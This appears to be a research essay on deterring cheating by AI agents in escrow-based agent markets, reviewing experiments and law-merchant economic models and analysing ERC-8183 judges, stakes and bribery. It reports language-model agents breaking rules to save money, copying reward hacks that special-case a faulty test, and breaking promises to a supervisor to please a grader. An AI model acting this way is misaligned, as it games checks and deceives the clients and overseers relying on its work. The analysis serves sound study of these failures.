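The condition assumes that a worker compares its options and picks the one with the smaller expected loss. A direct test would pay AI workers for jobs, assign them judges with different error rates, and check whether they stop cheating where the condition predicts. The closest existing experiments test parts of this.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose between obeying a rule and saving money. A regulation required buying from a vendor with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the researchers stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was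 $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed only 34% of the time and Gemma 4 only 48%, while five models still obeyed every time. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash went back to obeying every time.

Gemini's response to the large fine fits the condition, but its response to the small fine doesn't, because a penalty should never make cheating more attractive. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres in which parents came later after a lateness fine was introduced, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. A market that advertises a weak judge might therefore get more cheating from some models than one that only forbids cheating.

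By contrast, news that someone else had been penalized strongly increased obedience. With the small fine and a more neutral statement of the rule, Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed 8% of the time, but 92% of the time after learning that regulators had fined another company. This is encouraging for markets that publish verdicts. The models' choice is similar to the worker's in the shop analysis, but the fine would fall on the employer, the prompt described the odds only in words, and the models never had a case decided against them.

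*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found much less benefit from seeing someone else's cheating rejected. AI agents received programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. In most experiments, each agent could also read its teammates' earlier submissions, with a label showing whether the system had accepted them.

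Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the submissions. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results (34%) still cheated. In another experiment, the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. This reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

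The 68% figure is discouraging because that audit note is quite similar to a published verdict. But Vaid describes no penalty for the agent that copied the cheat. It had no payment or reputation to lose, so *L* was close to zero and the condition doesn't predict deterrence. The automatic check also rejected honest code for failing the faulty test, much like a judge who always convicts the innocent. The results are better evidence that a rejection doesn't teach agents that cheating is wrong than that penalties fail.

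The agents could also see how to cheat, because the record included the code. A market can publish that a worker faked an analysis without publishing the faked analysis, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the judge. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading. The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

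*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested penalties on the agents themselves. Ten agents running on Grok lived in a simulated town where they could work, vote, steal and hit one another. The researchers, who had developed the record-keeping system they were testing, compared a town without enforcement to towns where a proven report led to a sanction. One agent, Anchor, was instructed to provoke conflict and committed most of the crimes in every version. In the version that made reporting easiest, Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and a sanctioned agent's next crime typically came one hour of game time later.

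The other nine agents behaved more as the condition predicts. Over five runs, they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 when a report led to a sanction only some of the time, and 9 when proof was certain. These numbers are small, and runs with the same rules differed widely. There were only 11 reports when proof was certain, so any deterrence probably came more from the announcement in the agents' prompts than from experience. Assault in a simulated town is very different from a contract dispute, but the experiment does include reports, proof and punishment.

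In its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict it was supposed to create. If an agent doesn't count a sanction as a loss, the sanction adds nothing to *L*, however large it is. In a market, however, the owner loses the money. An owner whose worker keeps losing disputes can rewrite its instructions or switch to another model, so verdicts could still work on owners where they fail on agents, though the effect would take many jobs instead of one. Anchor also retaliated against agents that reported it. If convicted workers retaliated against clients, perhaps by complaining about them in turn, clients would report less and *d* would fall.

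A worker may also become too focused on pleasing the judge. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models learn to please their grader, the automated process that scores them in training, when their developers want something else. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each version further on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set the preferences were reversed.

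In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it then needed for the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. They conclude that training had made the model more sensitive to the grader's wishes, but caution that they studied a single training run and that most of their tasks were short programming problems.

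A grader in training differs from a judge in that no client complains to it, no money is at stake, and it scores the work without waiting for a dispute. But the late version did adjust its behaviour to what it thought an evaluator would reward, and deterrence needs agents that do this. However, such an agent aims for a favourable verdict, which is the same as aiming for good work only if the judge can tell good work from bad.

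The condition treats the hit rate as a single number, but a worker can choose how to cheat. Suppose the accurate judge catches 90% of fakes overall but only 30% of those that come with plausible code, because it seldom runs the code on the sales data. If clients still dispute half of the fakes and a tenth of the good analyses, the left side of the condition for fakes with plausible code is (0.15 − 0.01) × 200 = 28, so a worker gains by submitting them. A worker that has learned to look for what its evaluator misses will find this kind of fake sooner than one that cheats at random, and the judge's overall hit rate will fall as more workers copy it.

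## The law merchant model: a judge whose only power is the record

Once a worker's payment has left escrow, the judge can only write in a record. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked whether such a judge could keep medieval merchants honest when they traded with strangers. A merchant could sell poor goods at a fair and go home to another country, leaving the buyer with a verdict that nobody could enforce.

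### Trading without a judge

In the model, two traders meet, and each either deals honestly or cheats. Payoffs are scaled so that each trader earns 1 if both are honest. A trader that cheats an honest partner earns *α*, which is more than 1, and the partner loses *β*. If both cheat, neither earns anything, the same as if they had not traded.

| A trader's payoff | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
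|---|---|---|
| Trader is honest | 1 | −*β* |
| Trader cheats | *α* | 0 |

Milgrom and colleagues also assume that *α* − *β* is less than 2, so a cheat and a victim together earn less than two honest traders. In a single meeting, the traders face a prisoners' dilemma. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and lose the profit from honest trade.

Two traders who meet repeatedly can keep each other honest by threatening to retaliate. The threat can also work on traders who never meet the same partner twice, if strangers punish cheats on each other's behalf. Under a rule called adjusted tit-for-tat, a trader is honest unless its partner broke the rule in the previous round, in which case the trader cheats that partner. The offender must deal honestly in that round and take the loss, which restores its good standing. A trader that spares an offender also breaks the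 rule.

Whether traders follow the rule depends on the discount factor *δ*, which is what 1 earned in the next round is worth now. It is close to 1 if traders trade often and close to 0 if they trade rarely. Milgrom and colleagues prove that nobody gains by departing from the rule if

*δ* ≥ max[*β*/(1 + *β*), (*α* − 1)/(1 + *β*)]

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 2. Cheating an honest partner earns 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. In the next round the cheat loses 2 instead of earning 1, which leaves it 3 worse off, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the discount factor *δ* is at least 1/3. The offender must also be willing to take its punishment. If it cheats back, it loses nothing in that round, but the next partner punishes it instead. Cheating back saves it 2 now and leaves it 3 worse off a round later, so it accepts the punishment, and the rule works, only if *δ* is at least 2/3.

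The theorem holds for any way of pairing traders, but every trader has to know how its partner behaved in the previous round and, if the partner cheated, whether it was carrying out a deserved punishment. Milgrom and colleagues also prove that everyone cheats every time if traders know only their own past dealings and nothing a trader does can affect how later partners treat it. Merchants from distant cities could hardly have followed one another's dealings, and agents with different owners can't either, unless they rely on ratings that anyone can forge.

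### Adding a judge

The judge in the model keeps records and decides disputes but can't seize anything. Each round of trade has six steps:

1. Each trader may pay *Q* to ask the judge whether its partner has an unpaid award from an earlier dispute. Both traders learn who asked and what the answer was.
2. The two trade, and each deals honestly or cheats.
3. Either may complain to the judge at a cost of *C*, but only if it paid for a query in step 1.
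4. If the complainant dealt honestly and its partner cheated, the judge awards the complainant *J*. The judge never gets this wrong.
5. The loser either pays the award, which costs it *f*(*J*), or refuses, which costs it nothing for now.
6. The judge permanently lists any award that the loser did not pay.

Here *f* is a function, not the false-conviction rate. Paying an award costs the loser at least *J*, and more if it has to sell assets at a loss to raise the money.

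A trader with a clean record pays for the query. It then deals honestly if both traders queried and neither has an unpaid award, and otherwise cheats, which Milgrom and colleagues interpret as refusing to trade. It complains if its partner cheats, and if it loses a dispute itself, it pays. Everyone following this strategy is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader can gain by departing from it at any step, if and only if

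(1 − *Q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ max[(*α* − 1), *f*(*C*)]

The left side is the value of staying in business, since a trader in good standing earns 1 − *Q* in every later round. The award must cost the loser no more than this value and at least as much as the extra profit from cheating. It must also be large enough to cover the cost of complaining.

### Why traders query, complain and pay

Suppose again that *α* and *β* are 2 and *δ* is 0.8. A query costs 0.1, a complaint costs 0.3, and paying an award of *J* costs the loser *J*. Future trade is worth 0.9 × 0.8/0.2 = 3.6, so any award between 1 and 3.6 works. Suppose the judge awards 2.

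A trader that has cheated and lost its dispute can pay 2 and go on trading, or keep the 2 and never trade again. Future trade is worth 3.6 to it, so it pays. The victim has already lost 2, but it expects the cheat to pay, so it spends 0.3 on a complaint to collect 2. The complaint also puts the cheat on record, which benefits other traders even if the victim doesn't care about them. A trader considering cheating can see that it would gain 1 and then have to pay 2.

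It is harder to explain why a trader would pay 0.1 to query its partner's record. A cheat suffers only if later partners check its record, so each query mostly protects other traders, and a trader's own later partners never find out whether it made one. Milgrom and colleagues solve this by letting only traders who paid for a query complain. A trader that skips the query can be cheated without consequences, and its partner knows this. The trader then earns nothing in that round instead of 0.9.

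Dixit (2001), in *On Modes of Economic Governance*, reaches the same solution from the seller's side, by modeling a private business that sells information about past cheating. If the business also recorded cheating against people who weren't its customers, they would be protected without paying, so it does better to ignore their complaints.

Because the award has an upper limit, a harsher judge can deter less. If the judge awards 4, the cheat would rather lose 3.6 in future trade than pay. The victim expects this and doesn't spend 0.3 on a complaint, so the judge never hears about the cheating and the cheat's record stays clean.

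The condition does not include the victim's loss, *β*. With an award of 2, the victim still has a net loss of 0.4 for the round after paying for the query and the complaint. An award of 3.3 would leave the victim as well off as an honest trade would have, and is low enough that the cheat would still pay it, but deterrence doesn't require an award that high.

The system can withstand high costs if trade is frequent. In Milgrom and colleagues' most extreme example, cheating brings in seven times the honest profit, a query costs a third of that profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. Honest trade is still an equilibrium if *δ* is at least 0.9.

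This assumes that a trader can't return under another name. If a new identity costs less than the award, a cheat will buy one instead of paying the award. The award has to exceed the gain from cheating, so a new identity must also cost more than that gain. In the example, it would have to cost at least 1, the whole profit from an honest trade. New identities are easy to register in the ERC-8004 registries, so a worker there would have little reason to pay an award to avoid a bad record.

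### What the judge adds to reputation

In this model, traders, rather than the judge, punish a partner who has not paid an award against them, by refusing to deal with that partner. Traders learn whom to refuse from the judge, who could not enforce an award without their refusals. Milgrom and colleagues therefore argue that the judge makes reputation effective rather than replacing it. Likewise, in agent markets, a verdict that other agents never look up would affect only the money in escrow.

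The record can also be very short, because a trader needs to know only whether its partner has an unpaid award, and it can find out by asking in one place. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, contrasts this with blockchains that store every transaction, which he considers far more information than honest trade requires. ERC-8004 compares even less well, because its registries store a great deal of feedback that nobody has checked, while the judge in the model looks into each dispute before recording anything. Almendares adds that the model requires some centralisation, which is useful when people may disagree about what counts as cheating.

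A clean record in this system means that a trader has paid any awards against it, though it may still have cheated. This is harmless in the model because the judge catches every reported cheat and awards more than the cheat gained. If the judge misses some fakes, a worker might profit by continuing to fake and paying whenever it loses, and its record would look the same as the record of a worker that never faked anything. A market with fallible judges would therefore have a reason to keep paid awards on the record too, but a convicted worker would then gain less by paying.

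Errors also narrow the range of awards that deter faking. In the shop analysis, a good record is worth 100 to the worker, and faking saves it 40. With a perfect judge and clients who dispute every fake, any award between 40 and 100 would deter the worker, even with nothing in escrow. With the accurate judge of the deterrence condition, and clients who seldom dispute good work, the minimum is 91, as before. With the inaccurate judge, the minimum is 154, which is more than the record is worth, so the worker would abandon its record rather than pay. A judge whose only power is the record therefore has to be more accurate than one who can also return the payment.

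The arrangement is cheap to run if it works. In equilibrium, no dispute reaches the judge, as in Schwartzbach's escrow contract, so the only regular expense is the query. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that this expense helps explain why state courts eventually took over. When a court can seize property, merchants don't need to check one another's records, and the savings grew with the volume of trade. State courts would probably save software agents less, because agents can look up a record almost for free, although someone still has to pay the judge.

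### A judge who threatens honest traders

A judge who controls the record can also threaten to falsify it. Milgrom and colleagues add one such threat to the model. Before the traders pay for their queries, the judge may demand a bribe from a trader with a clean record. If the trader refuses and then makes a query, the judge falsely tells the trader's partner that the trader has not paid an award. Milgrom and colleagues assume that the judge always carries out the threat, since otherwise the trader could ignore it.

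A trader that has never paid a bribe refuses any demand for one and sits out the round without making a query. A trader that has paid before pays any demand up to *α* − *Q*, the most it could make by cheating in that round. The judge demands that amount from anyone who has paid before and nothing from anyone else. A trader that pays a bribe also cheats its partner in the same round and ignores the award, because the judge will take all its later profits anyway.

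Paying even once therefore makes the trader a permanent target. With *α* at 2 and *Q* at 0.1, a trader that pays a trivial bribe makes at most 1.9 in the current round and nothing afterward. If it refuses, it makes nothing now but 0.9 in every later round, which is worth 3.6 when *δ* is 0.8. The trader refuses, so the judge loses a query fee and gains nothing. The judge does better not to demand a bribe. This deterrent works even if no other trader hears about the demand.

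Milgrom and colleagues show that these strategies are an equilibrium if the condition for honest trade holds and, in addition,

*α* ≤ 1 + (1 − *Q*)(2*δ* − 1)/(1 − *δ*)

This second condition is stricter. In the example, honest trade requires a discount factor of at least 0.53, and refusing the bribe requires at least 0.68. The table applies both conditions to the three sets of numbers that Milgrom and colleagues use to show that the system can tolerate high costs. In each set, half of any payment is lost in the transfer.

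| Earnings from cheating (*α*) | Query cost (*Q*) | Complaint cost (*C*) | Lowest *δ* for honest trade | Lowest *δ* for refusing the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

At the discount factors in the original examples (fourth column), traders would be honest with an honest judge but would give in to an extortionate one.

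The result also depends on what traders expect the judge to do next. If a trader thought the judge would take one small bribe and stop there, the trader would lose less by paying than by missing a round. Refusing to pay is one possible equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't show that traders would settle on it.

Wikisum's *Milgrom, North, and Weingast*, an anonymous set of graduate-school notes, objects that each trader may fear being the only one who doesn't pay a bribe, which would make bribery another prisoners' dilemma. This fear has little basis in the model, where a trader that refuses loses one round of profit whether or not others pay, and the judge's lie affects only that round. The fear would be more reasonable in a market for agents, where the judge could enter a false verdict that stays on the record, and clients would move to rivals that had paid. A worker that refused would then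 lose later business too, so it would no longer have a reason to refuse.

In Dixit's model, the seller of information can make the same threat, and a customer who has suffered it once never comes back. If serving customers costs almost nothing, the seller stays honest as long as the discount factor, adjusted for the chance that the seller or the customer drops out of the market, is above about one half. By the same formula, the threshold rises to two thirds if costs take up half of the fee. A judge with thin margins has less to lose by driving customers away, so competition that lowers the price of judging could make extortion more tempting.

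Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out other kinds of corruption. They expect the hardest to prevent to be a bribe from a trader that has an unpaid award and wants the judge to hide it. That trader can cheat its next partner, ignore the new award and share the proceeds with the judge. The trader and the judge both want the bribe, so neither refuses it, and the victim doesn't know about it. No trader in the model pays to win a dispute, because the judge's awards are always correct. Dixit does consider a seller who takes money to let someone cheat a customer. If some traders always cheat, the customer can't tell whether the seller was corrupt or the partner was one of those traders.

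### What happened at the Champagne fairs

The paper's main historical example is the Champagne fairs, which took place six times a year in four towns and were the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Milgrom and colleagues thought the fairs worked much like the model. Merchants there didn't have to query a record, but the organisers admitted only those in good standing, so a merchant's presence showed that he had paid any awards against him. Milgrom and colleagues called the model a stylization and did not tie it to a particular place or date.

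Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) re-examined the historical evidence in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* and found no private judges. The wardens who ran the fairs' own court were officials of the count of Champagne and, after 1285, of the French king. By the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could appeal to higher courts, as one from Genoa did in 1306 after the wardens dismissed his claim for payment. Foreign merchants could also choose to take their cases to the count's ordinary courts, the town courts or the church courts. One priory's court had so much business that it usually sat until midnight on the last day of its jurisdiction.

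Milgrom and colleagues themselves mentioned that a merchant caught cheating at a fair went to jail. The judge in their model cannot jail anyone, so this evidence weakens the case that the record was what deterred cheating.

The wardens did depend on exclusion once a debtor had left Champagne. From about 1260 they could write to the authorities where he was staying and, after at least three letters, threaten to bar all merchants under their jurisdiction from the fairs. In a case of 1299–1300 they threatened London's merchants with such a ban because the mayor would not act against a Florentine there. These threats often achieved little. The London authorities put the wardens off for seven years, and some merchants attended the fairs despite a ban. Edwards and Ogilvie find no evidence that anyone used these bans to enforce ordinary contracts before 1260, by which time the fairs had flourished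 for eighty years.

Edwards and Ogilvie's explanation for those eighty years is close to the model. A debtor who ran away could escape the courts only by staying away from the fairs for good, so he paid as long as future trade there was worth more to him than the debt. This is the model's condition for paying an award, with a public court in place of the private judge. Edwards and Ogilvie dispute only that merchants relied on reputation in place of public courts, not that it mattered at the fairs.

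Historians and economists disagree about the rest of medieval Europe too. Benson (2010), in *It Takes Two Invisible Hands to Make a Market*, describes commercial law that merchants made, adjudicated and enforced themselves, and argues that such a system evolves wherever commerce does. Sachs (2006), in *From St. Ives to Cyberspace*, calls the standard story of the law merchant a modern distortion. The charters and court cases that Edwards and Ogilvie cite are strong evidence for public courts in Champagne itself.

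Their findings don't affect the theorems, which are about what traders would do under stated assumptions. But they remove the best-known evidence that a judge with no power except the record ever supported trade on a large scale. The theorem shows that traders who already follow the rules have no reason to stop, but a market in which nobody queries and everybody cheats is also an equilibrium of the same game. A historical case would have been evidence that traders can start following the rules. *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014) quotes a related complaint from the economist Oliver Williamson that the law merchant paper never describes which real transactions meet its conditions.

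An agent market with escrow is closer to the fairs as Edwards and Ogilvie describe them than to the law merchant model. The judge has power over the money while the contract holds it, much as the wardens had power over merchants who were still in Champagne. Afterward, the judge has only the record. However, escrow could also make the record a weaker deterrent. In Masten and Prüfer's model, courts weaken reputation because traders who can rely on a court will deal with partners they would otherwise have refused. Similarly, a client that expects to get its money back may hire a cheap worker with a bad record, and that worker then loses less by having one.

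## What it means to trust the judge

The calculations so far assumed that everyone knew the judge's hit rate and false-conviction rate. In a market, the worker decides whether to fake the job, and the client decides whether to complain, before either has seen a verdict, so they act on beliefs about the judge that they mostly can't check. Trusting the judge means holding five separate beliefs: that it is competent, that it is impartial, that it sees authentic evidence, that it will answer in time, and that other agents will heed it.

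### How each belief can fail

A competent judge can tell a good result from a bad one for the kind of job in dispute. A judge that is excellent at finding bugs may be very bad at deciding whether an analysis should have covered the shops that closed in June. If a judge assumes that "last year" meant the calendar year when the contract meant the financial year, it will rule against an honest worker even though no one acted in bad faith.

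An impartial judge favors neither party. Average accuracy is poor evidence of impartiality. Suppose a tenth of all honest jobs in dispute come from a competitor of the judge's owner, and the judge always convicts the competitor but never convicts any other honest worker. Its false-conviction rate is 0.1, the same as the accurate judge's, but the competitor faces a rate of 1 and would do better to leave the market.

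Even a competent and impartial judge depends on what the parties show it. The client could give the worker one sales file and the judge another. The judge would rerun the code, get different estimates and convict the worker. In the forum thread on *ERC-8183*, the job standard drafted by Crapis and colleagues, one developer describes a remedy from their own system, which attaches hashes of the input and output to every run of the model. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. If the hashes match, the parties can argue only about the quality of the work. For the shop analysis, the client would also have to commit to the hash of its sales file before the worker starts.

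A judge may also fail to give a usable verdict. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, had 14 language models score 120 answers each and passed the decisions to an escrow contract that refunds the client if no verdict arrives. GLM-5.3 gave no usable decision on 39 answers, in 38 cases because it used up its output limit. Across all the models and two small committees of them, 232 of 1,920 decisions were missing or unreadable, which led to refunds. Accepting scores with stray text around them turned 91 of those refunds into verdicts, including 67 where the worker was paid and had previously gone unpaid because of the judge's formatting.

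Finally, other agents have to heed the verdict. A conviction recorded on one blockchain doesn't affect a worker whose next clients check a different one, and a client that always takes the lowest bid ignores every verdict. Whether agents should heed a judge depends on how accurate it is. In the earlier examples, the accurate judge is nine times as likely to convict a cheat as an honest worker once a dispute reaches it. The inaccurate judge is only one and a half times as likely, so a sensible client would give its convictions little weight.

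### What doubt does to deterrence

With the accurate judge, and clients who dispute half of the fakes and a tenth of the good work, the left side of the deterrence condition is 0.44 × *L*, which must exceed the 40 that a worker saves by faking the shop analysis.

Let *s* be the share of other agents that act on verdicts. If a worker's future profit falls in proportion, a conviction costs it the payment of 100 and *s* times the 100 that its good record would have brought in:

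*L* = 100 + 100*s*

With escrow, the judge still deters the fake when *s* is zero, but only barely. If the judge can only mark the record, *L* is 100*s*, and the condition holds only when *s* exceeds 40/44, or about 0.91, so more than nine in ten potential clients must believe the judge enough to turn a convicted worker away. The required share may be even higher, because a worker that can handle only a few jobs at a time might stay fully booked with clients who ignore verdicts.

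Escrow can't make up for doubt among clients who have received bad work. If they think complaining is pointless and dispute only 20% of bad work, the left side is (0.18 − 0.01) × 200 = 34, which is below 40. Cheating is then profitable, even though the judge is as accurate as before and controls the money, and every other agent heeds it.

| Share of agents that act on verdicts | Escrow, clients dispute 50% of fakes | Escrow, clients dispute 20% | Record only, 50% | Record only, 20% |
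|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 25.5 | 22 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 88 | 34 | 44 | 17 |

Clients that doubt the judge give up small claims before large ones. With a filing fee of 12, a client will dispute a job worth 100 even if it thinks the judge upholds only one true complaint in five. On a job worth 20, a client that expects to win half the time won't file, because it expects to recover only 10 on average, although with an accurate judge it would have recovered an average of 18.

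The worker's beliefs also matter. If the worker thinks the hit rate is 0.4, it calculates the left side as (0.20 − 0.01) × 200 = 38 and fakes the analysis. The worker is wrong and would have earned more by working honestly, but the client still gets a fake. Similarly, a judge that everyone overrates deters cheating until somebody tests it.

Experience won't necessarily correct mistaken beliefs about a judge. A judge may hear few cases because everyone trusts it and workers don't cheat, or because everyone distrusts it and clients don't complain. Somebody would have to inspect undisputed work to tell which is true.

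### ERC-8183: a single judge for every job

*ERC-8183*, which is still a draft, illustrates what agents take on trust in practice because it builds the judge into the payment. Crapis and colleagues call the worker the provider and the judge the evaluator. Each job has exactly one judge, a blockchain account that may belong to a person, an AI agent or a program.

| State of the job | Who can act | What they can do |
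|---|---|---|
| Open | Client and worker | Agree on a price; the client can then pay into escrow or cancel |
| Funded | Worker and judge | The worker can submit its result; the judge can reject the job before that |
| Submitted | Judge | Approve or reject |
| Completed | Nobody | The worker has the payment, minus any fees |
| Rejected | Nobody | The client has its money back |
| Expired | Nobody | The client has its money back |

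Once the deadline has passed, anyone can trigger a refund for a job that is still in the Funded or Submitted state.

The judge rules on every submission, whether or not the client objects, so *d* and *e* are both 1 in the deterrence condition. If the verdicts also go into the worker's record, so that *L* is 200, the left side of the condition rises from 88 to 160 for the accurate judge. But an honest worker's expected loss from false convictions also rises, from 2 to 20 per job. With the inaccurate judge, that loss would be 80, more than the 60 that honest work earns, so honest workers should refuse the job.

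Crapis and colleagues warn that "a malicious evaluator can complete or reject arbitrarily", and recommend reputation or staking for high-value jobs without specifying either. Sun and colleagues ran the unmodified contract on jobs with one right answer, computing the hash of a document, and scripted the judge's behaviour. The contract had no way to act independently of the judge. It paid for all 12 wrong submissions, because the judge approved them, and for only 8 of the 16 correct ones, because the judge rejected or ignored the rest. These figures are not error rates, since the experimenters chose the verdicts.

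A worker has to trust whoever runs the contract as well as the judge. In the reference code that accompanies the draft, an administrator can replace the contract's program and raise the platform's fee until fees take the whole payment. The contract applies the fee in force when the judge approves the work, not when the worker accepted the job.

### Who appoints the judge

The client names the judge when it creates the job. The worker can look at the judge's account before accepting the job, but its only protection is to turn the job down. The client may name itself as judge, which gives it a right of refusal and leaves the worker without an independent judge.

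A contributor to the ERC-8183 thread describes the reverse case, in which one actor controls both the worker's account and the judge's. The worker delivers nothing of value, the judge approves it, and the escrow pays. The client loses its money, but the public record shows an ordinary completed job, so a reputation system that uses the record would give the worker credit. Another contributor replied that a contract can check that two addresses are different, but not that they have different owners.

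That contributor's team had built a version that picks the judge at random from accounts that have put up a stake, instead of letting the client choose. Accounts with larger stakes have better odds, and new accounts must wait about 24 hours to become eligible. A client can no longer just appoint itself, and a worker's second account is picked only some of the time.

This is a real improvement, but workers can exploit the timing of the draw. The contract picks the judge when the client funds the job, before the worker delivers. A worker that owns a tenth of the stake will therefore know which tenth of its jobs its own account is going to judge, and can fake those while doing the others properly. A worker that owns no judge still has plenty of time to find its judge and offer a bribe. If the contract drew the judge after delivery, workers couldn't choose which jobs to fake based on the draw,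 and they would have less time to bribe the judge.

*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists two further ways to rig the appointment of a judge. An attacker can fill the pool with Sybil identities, or watch for a pending assignment and get its own judge in first. The required stake limits the benefit of extra identities, because splitting one stake among many accounts doesn't improve the odds in a stake-weighted draw.

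### Final rejections and silent judges

A rejection under *ERC-8183* is final. The contract sends the refund in the same transaction, so the escrow would be empty even if an appeal succeeded. The judge can also reject before the worker has submitted anything, when the worker may already have spent its 40 on computing.

The verdict is also all or nothing. A worker whose estimates are right but whose summary lacks a paragraph can lose as much as one that invented the whole table. In an early reply to Crapis and colleagues, a developer of another escrow system, Alkahest, suggested letting a rejected job return to the Funded state, so that the worker could fix a small fault or another worker could try. Alkahest has no rejected state. Its judges can change their decisions, and workers can resubmit until the deadline. Retries would reduce honest workers' losses from a judge's mistakes, but they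 would also let a cheat keep submitting fakes until the judge accepts one. If the accurate judge misses one fake in ten, independently each time, a cheat with five attempts has about a 41% chance of getting a fake accepted.

If the judge doesn't answer by the deadline, the client gets its money back and the worker goes unpaid, just as if the judge had rejected the work. A client that wants a free analysis therefore needs only a judge that does nothing, and it is much harder to prove that an idle judge was corrupt than one that rejected good work. Crapis and colleagues suggest recording an expired job as neutral, or as a mild mark against the client or the worker, but they don't suggest any mark against a judge that failed to answer.

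The client also chooses the deadline, and the reference code requires only that it be more than five minutes away. A worker that delivers in the last minute may leave even a diligent judge too little time. The judge can still approve after the deadline, but only if nobody has claimed the refund first. In Sun and colleagues' tests, 8 of 12 late approvals went through, and payment depended on whether the approval or the refund claim arrived first.

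### What the judge earns

The draft doesn't specify how to pay the judge. The reference code gives it a percentage of the payment when it approves and nothing when it rejects. At 5%, the judge earns 5 for approving the shop analysis and loses a transaction fee for rejecting it. A judge that cares only about this income approves everything, so its hit rate is zero and it deters nobody.

Even an honest judge has a reason not to reject an analysis it finds to be fake, because rejecting it costs a transaction fee and letting the deadline pass is free. The client gets a refund either way. But if the judge lets the deadline pass, the record shows the job as expired instead of rejected, and the worker keeps most or all of its future profit.

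A contributor to the same thread argued for charging on rejection as well, so that the fee pays for the evaluation and doesn't reward approval. That seems clearly right, although the fee would presumably have to come out of the client's refund. The same contributor pointed out that a percentage brings in little on small jobs. At 0.5%, a $5 job earned the judge 2 cents, while the transaction cost between 1 and 5 cents. The team with the random draw later replaced the percentage with a fixed fee for each evaluation, capped at the price of the job. The judge now earns enough to make the work worthwhile, but on a very small job the fee can take the entire payment.

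Under the standard as written, the client appoints the judge, which gives the judge a reason to favor the client, while the fee in the reference code gives it a reason to favor the worker. There is no reason to expect these incentives to cancel out. A judge that hopes for repeat business might reject whatever the client wants rejected and approve everything else.

### Judges in use

Few deployments exist, and the one with real users has the simplest arrangement, a single account acting as judge. This is CardZero's system, which a participant in the ERC-8183 thread welcomed as the first production deployment they knew of. Its developer chose a single account for the first version because the standard allows a more elaborate judge later. The contract also writes completed jobs into a reputation registry, so every client that reads the registry is trusting that account too.

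Forkast's *The Machine as Buyer* describes Virtuals, a marketplace where agents hire one another and every transaction includes an evaluation phase. In the thread, the operator of a similar system outside the blockchain, running since December 2025 with an AI coordinator as judge, reported that most of the complexity is in the judge. The operator said that making it reliable for subjective work, such as research, took many revisions.

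The system with the random draw was still on a test network in its latest reports. Its developers gave away the tokens for staking, then dropped the staking requirement in May 2026 while they prepared for a security audit, which they have since rescheduled. Testing has shown that the mechanism runs, but it is still unknown whether judges would behave any better with real money at stake.

### The price of a verdict

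A judge's impartiality can be treated as an incentive problem, like the worker's honesty. Suppose a judge earns a fee of 5 per case, hears one case per period, and has a discount factor of 0.95. Its future fees are worth 5 × 0.95/0.05 = 95 today. If every corrupt verdict were discovered and ended the judge's career, the judge would refuse a bribe of 90 and accept one of 100.

Now suppose corruption comes to light only half the time, and the judge has also put up a stake *S* that it then forfeits. It refuses a bribe of 100 if

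0.5 × (95 + *S*) ≥ 100

so the stake has to be at least 105. More generally, for a bribe *B*, a detection probability *q* and future fees worth *V*, the stake has to be at least *B*/*q* − *V*. If corruption comes to light one time in ten, that is 905.

Sun and colleagues derive a similar bound for panels of judges. For a single judge, their bound gives a stake of 200 because it leaves out future fees. That figure is right for a judge that has only just registered and has no existing business to lose. Without a stake, such a judge would sell its verdict for almost nothing, however much money is in escrow.

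The figure of 95 holds only if judging is free. If the judge spends 3 on computing for each case, its future business is worth only 38, and the stake has to rise to 162. If the market pushes fees down to cost, stakes have to make up for nearly all of the lost future business.

A bribe can also be larger than 100. A worker whose fake has reached the accurate judge expects to lose 0.9 × 200 = 180, and should be willing to pay up to that much for a certain acquittal. Deterring that bribe takes a stake of 265. A client who received a sound analysis can gain only its 100 from a false conviction. If judges sell verdicts, workers can therefore usually outbid clients, so corruption should mainly lower the hit rate.

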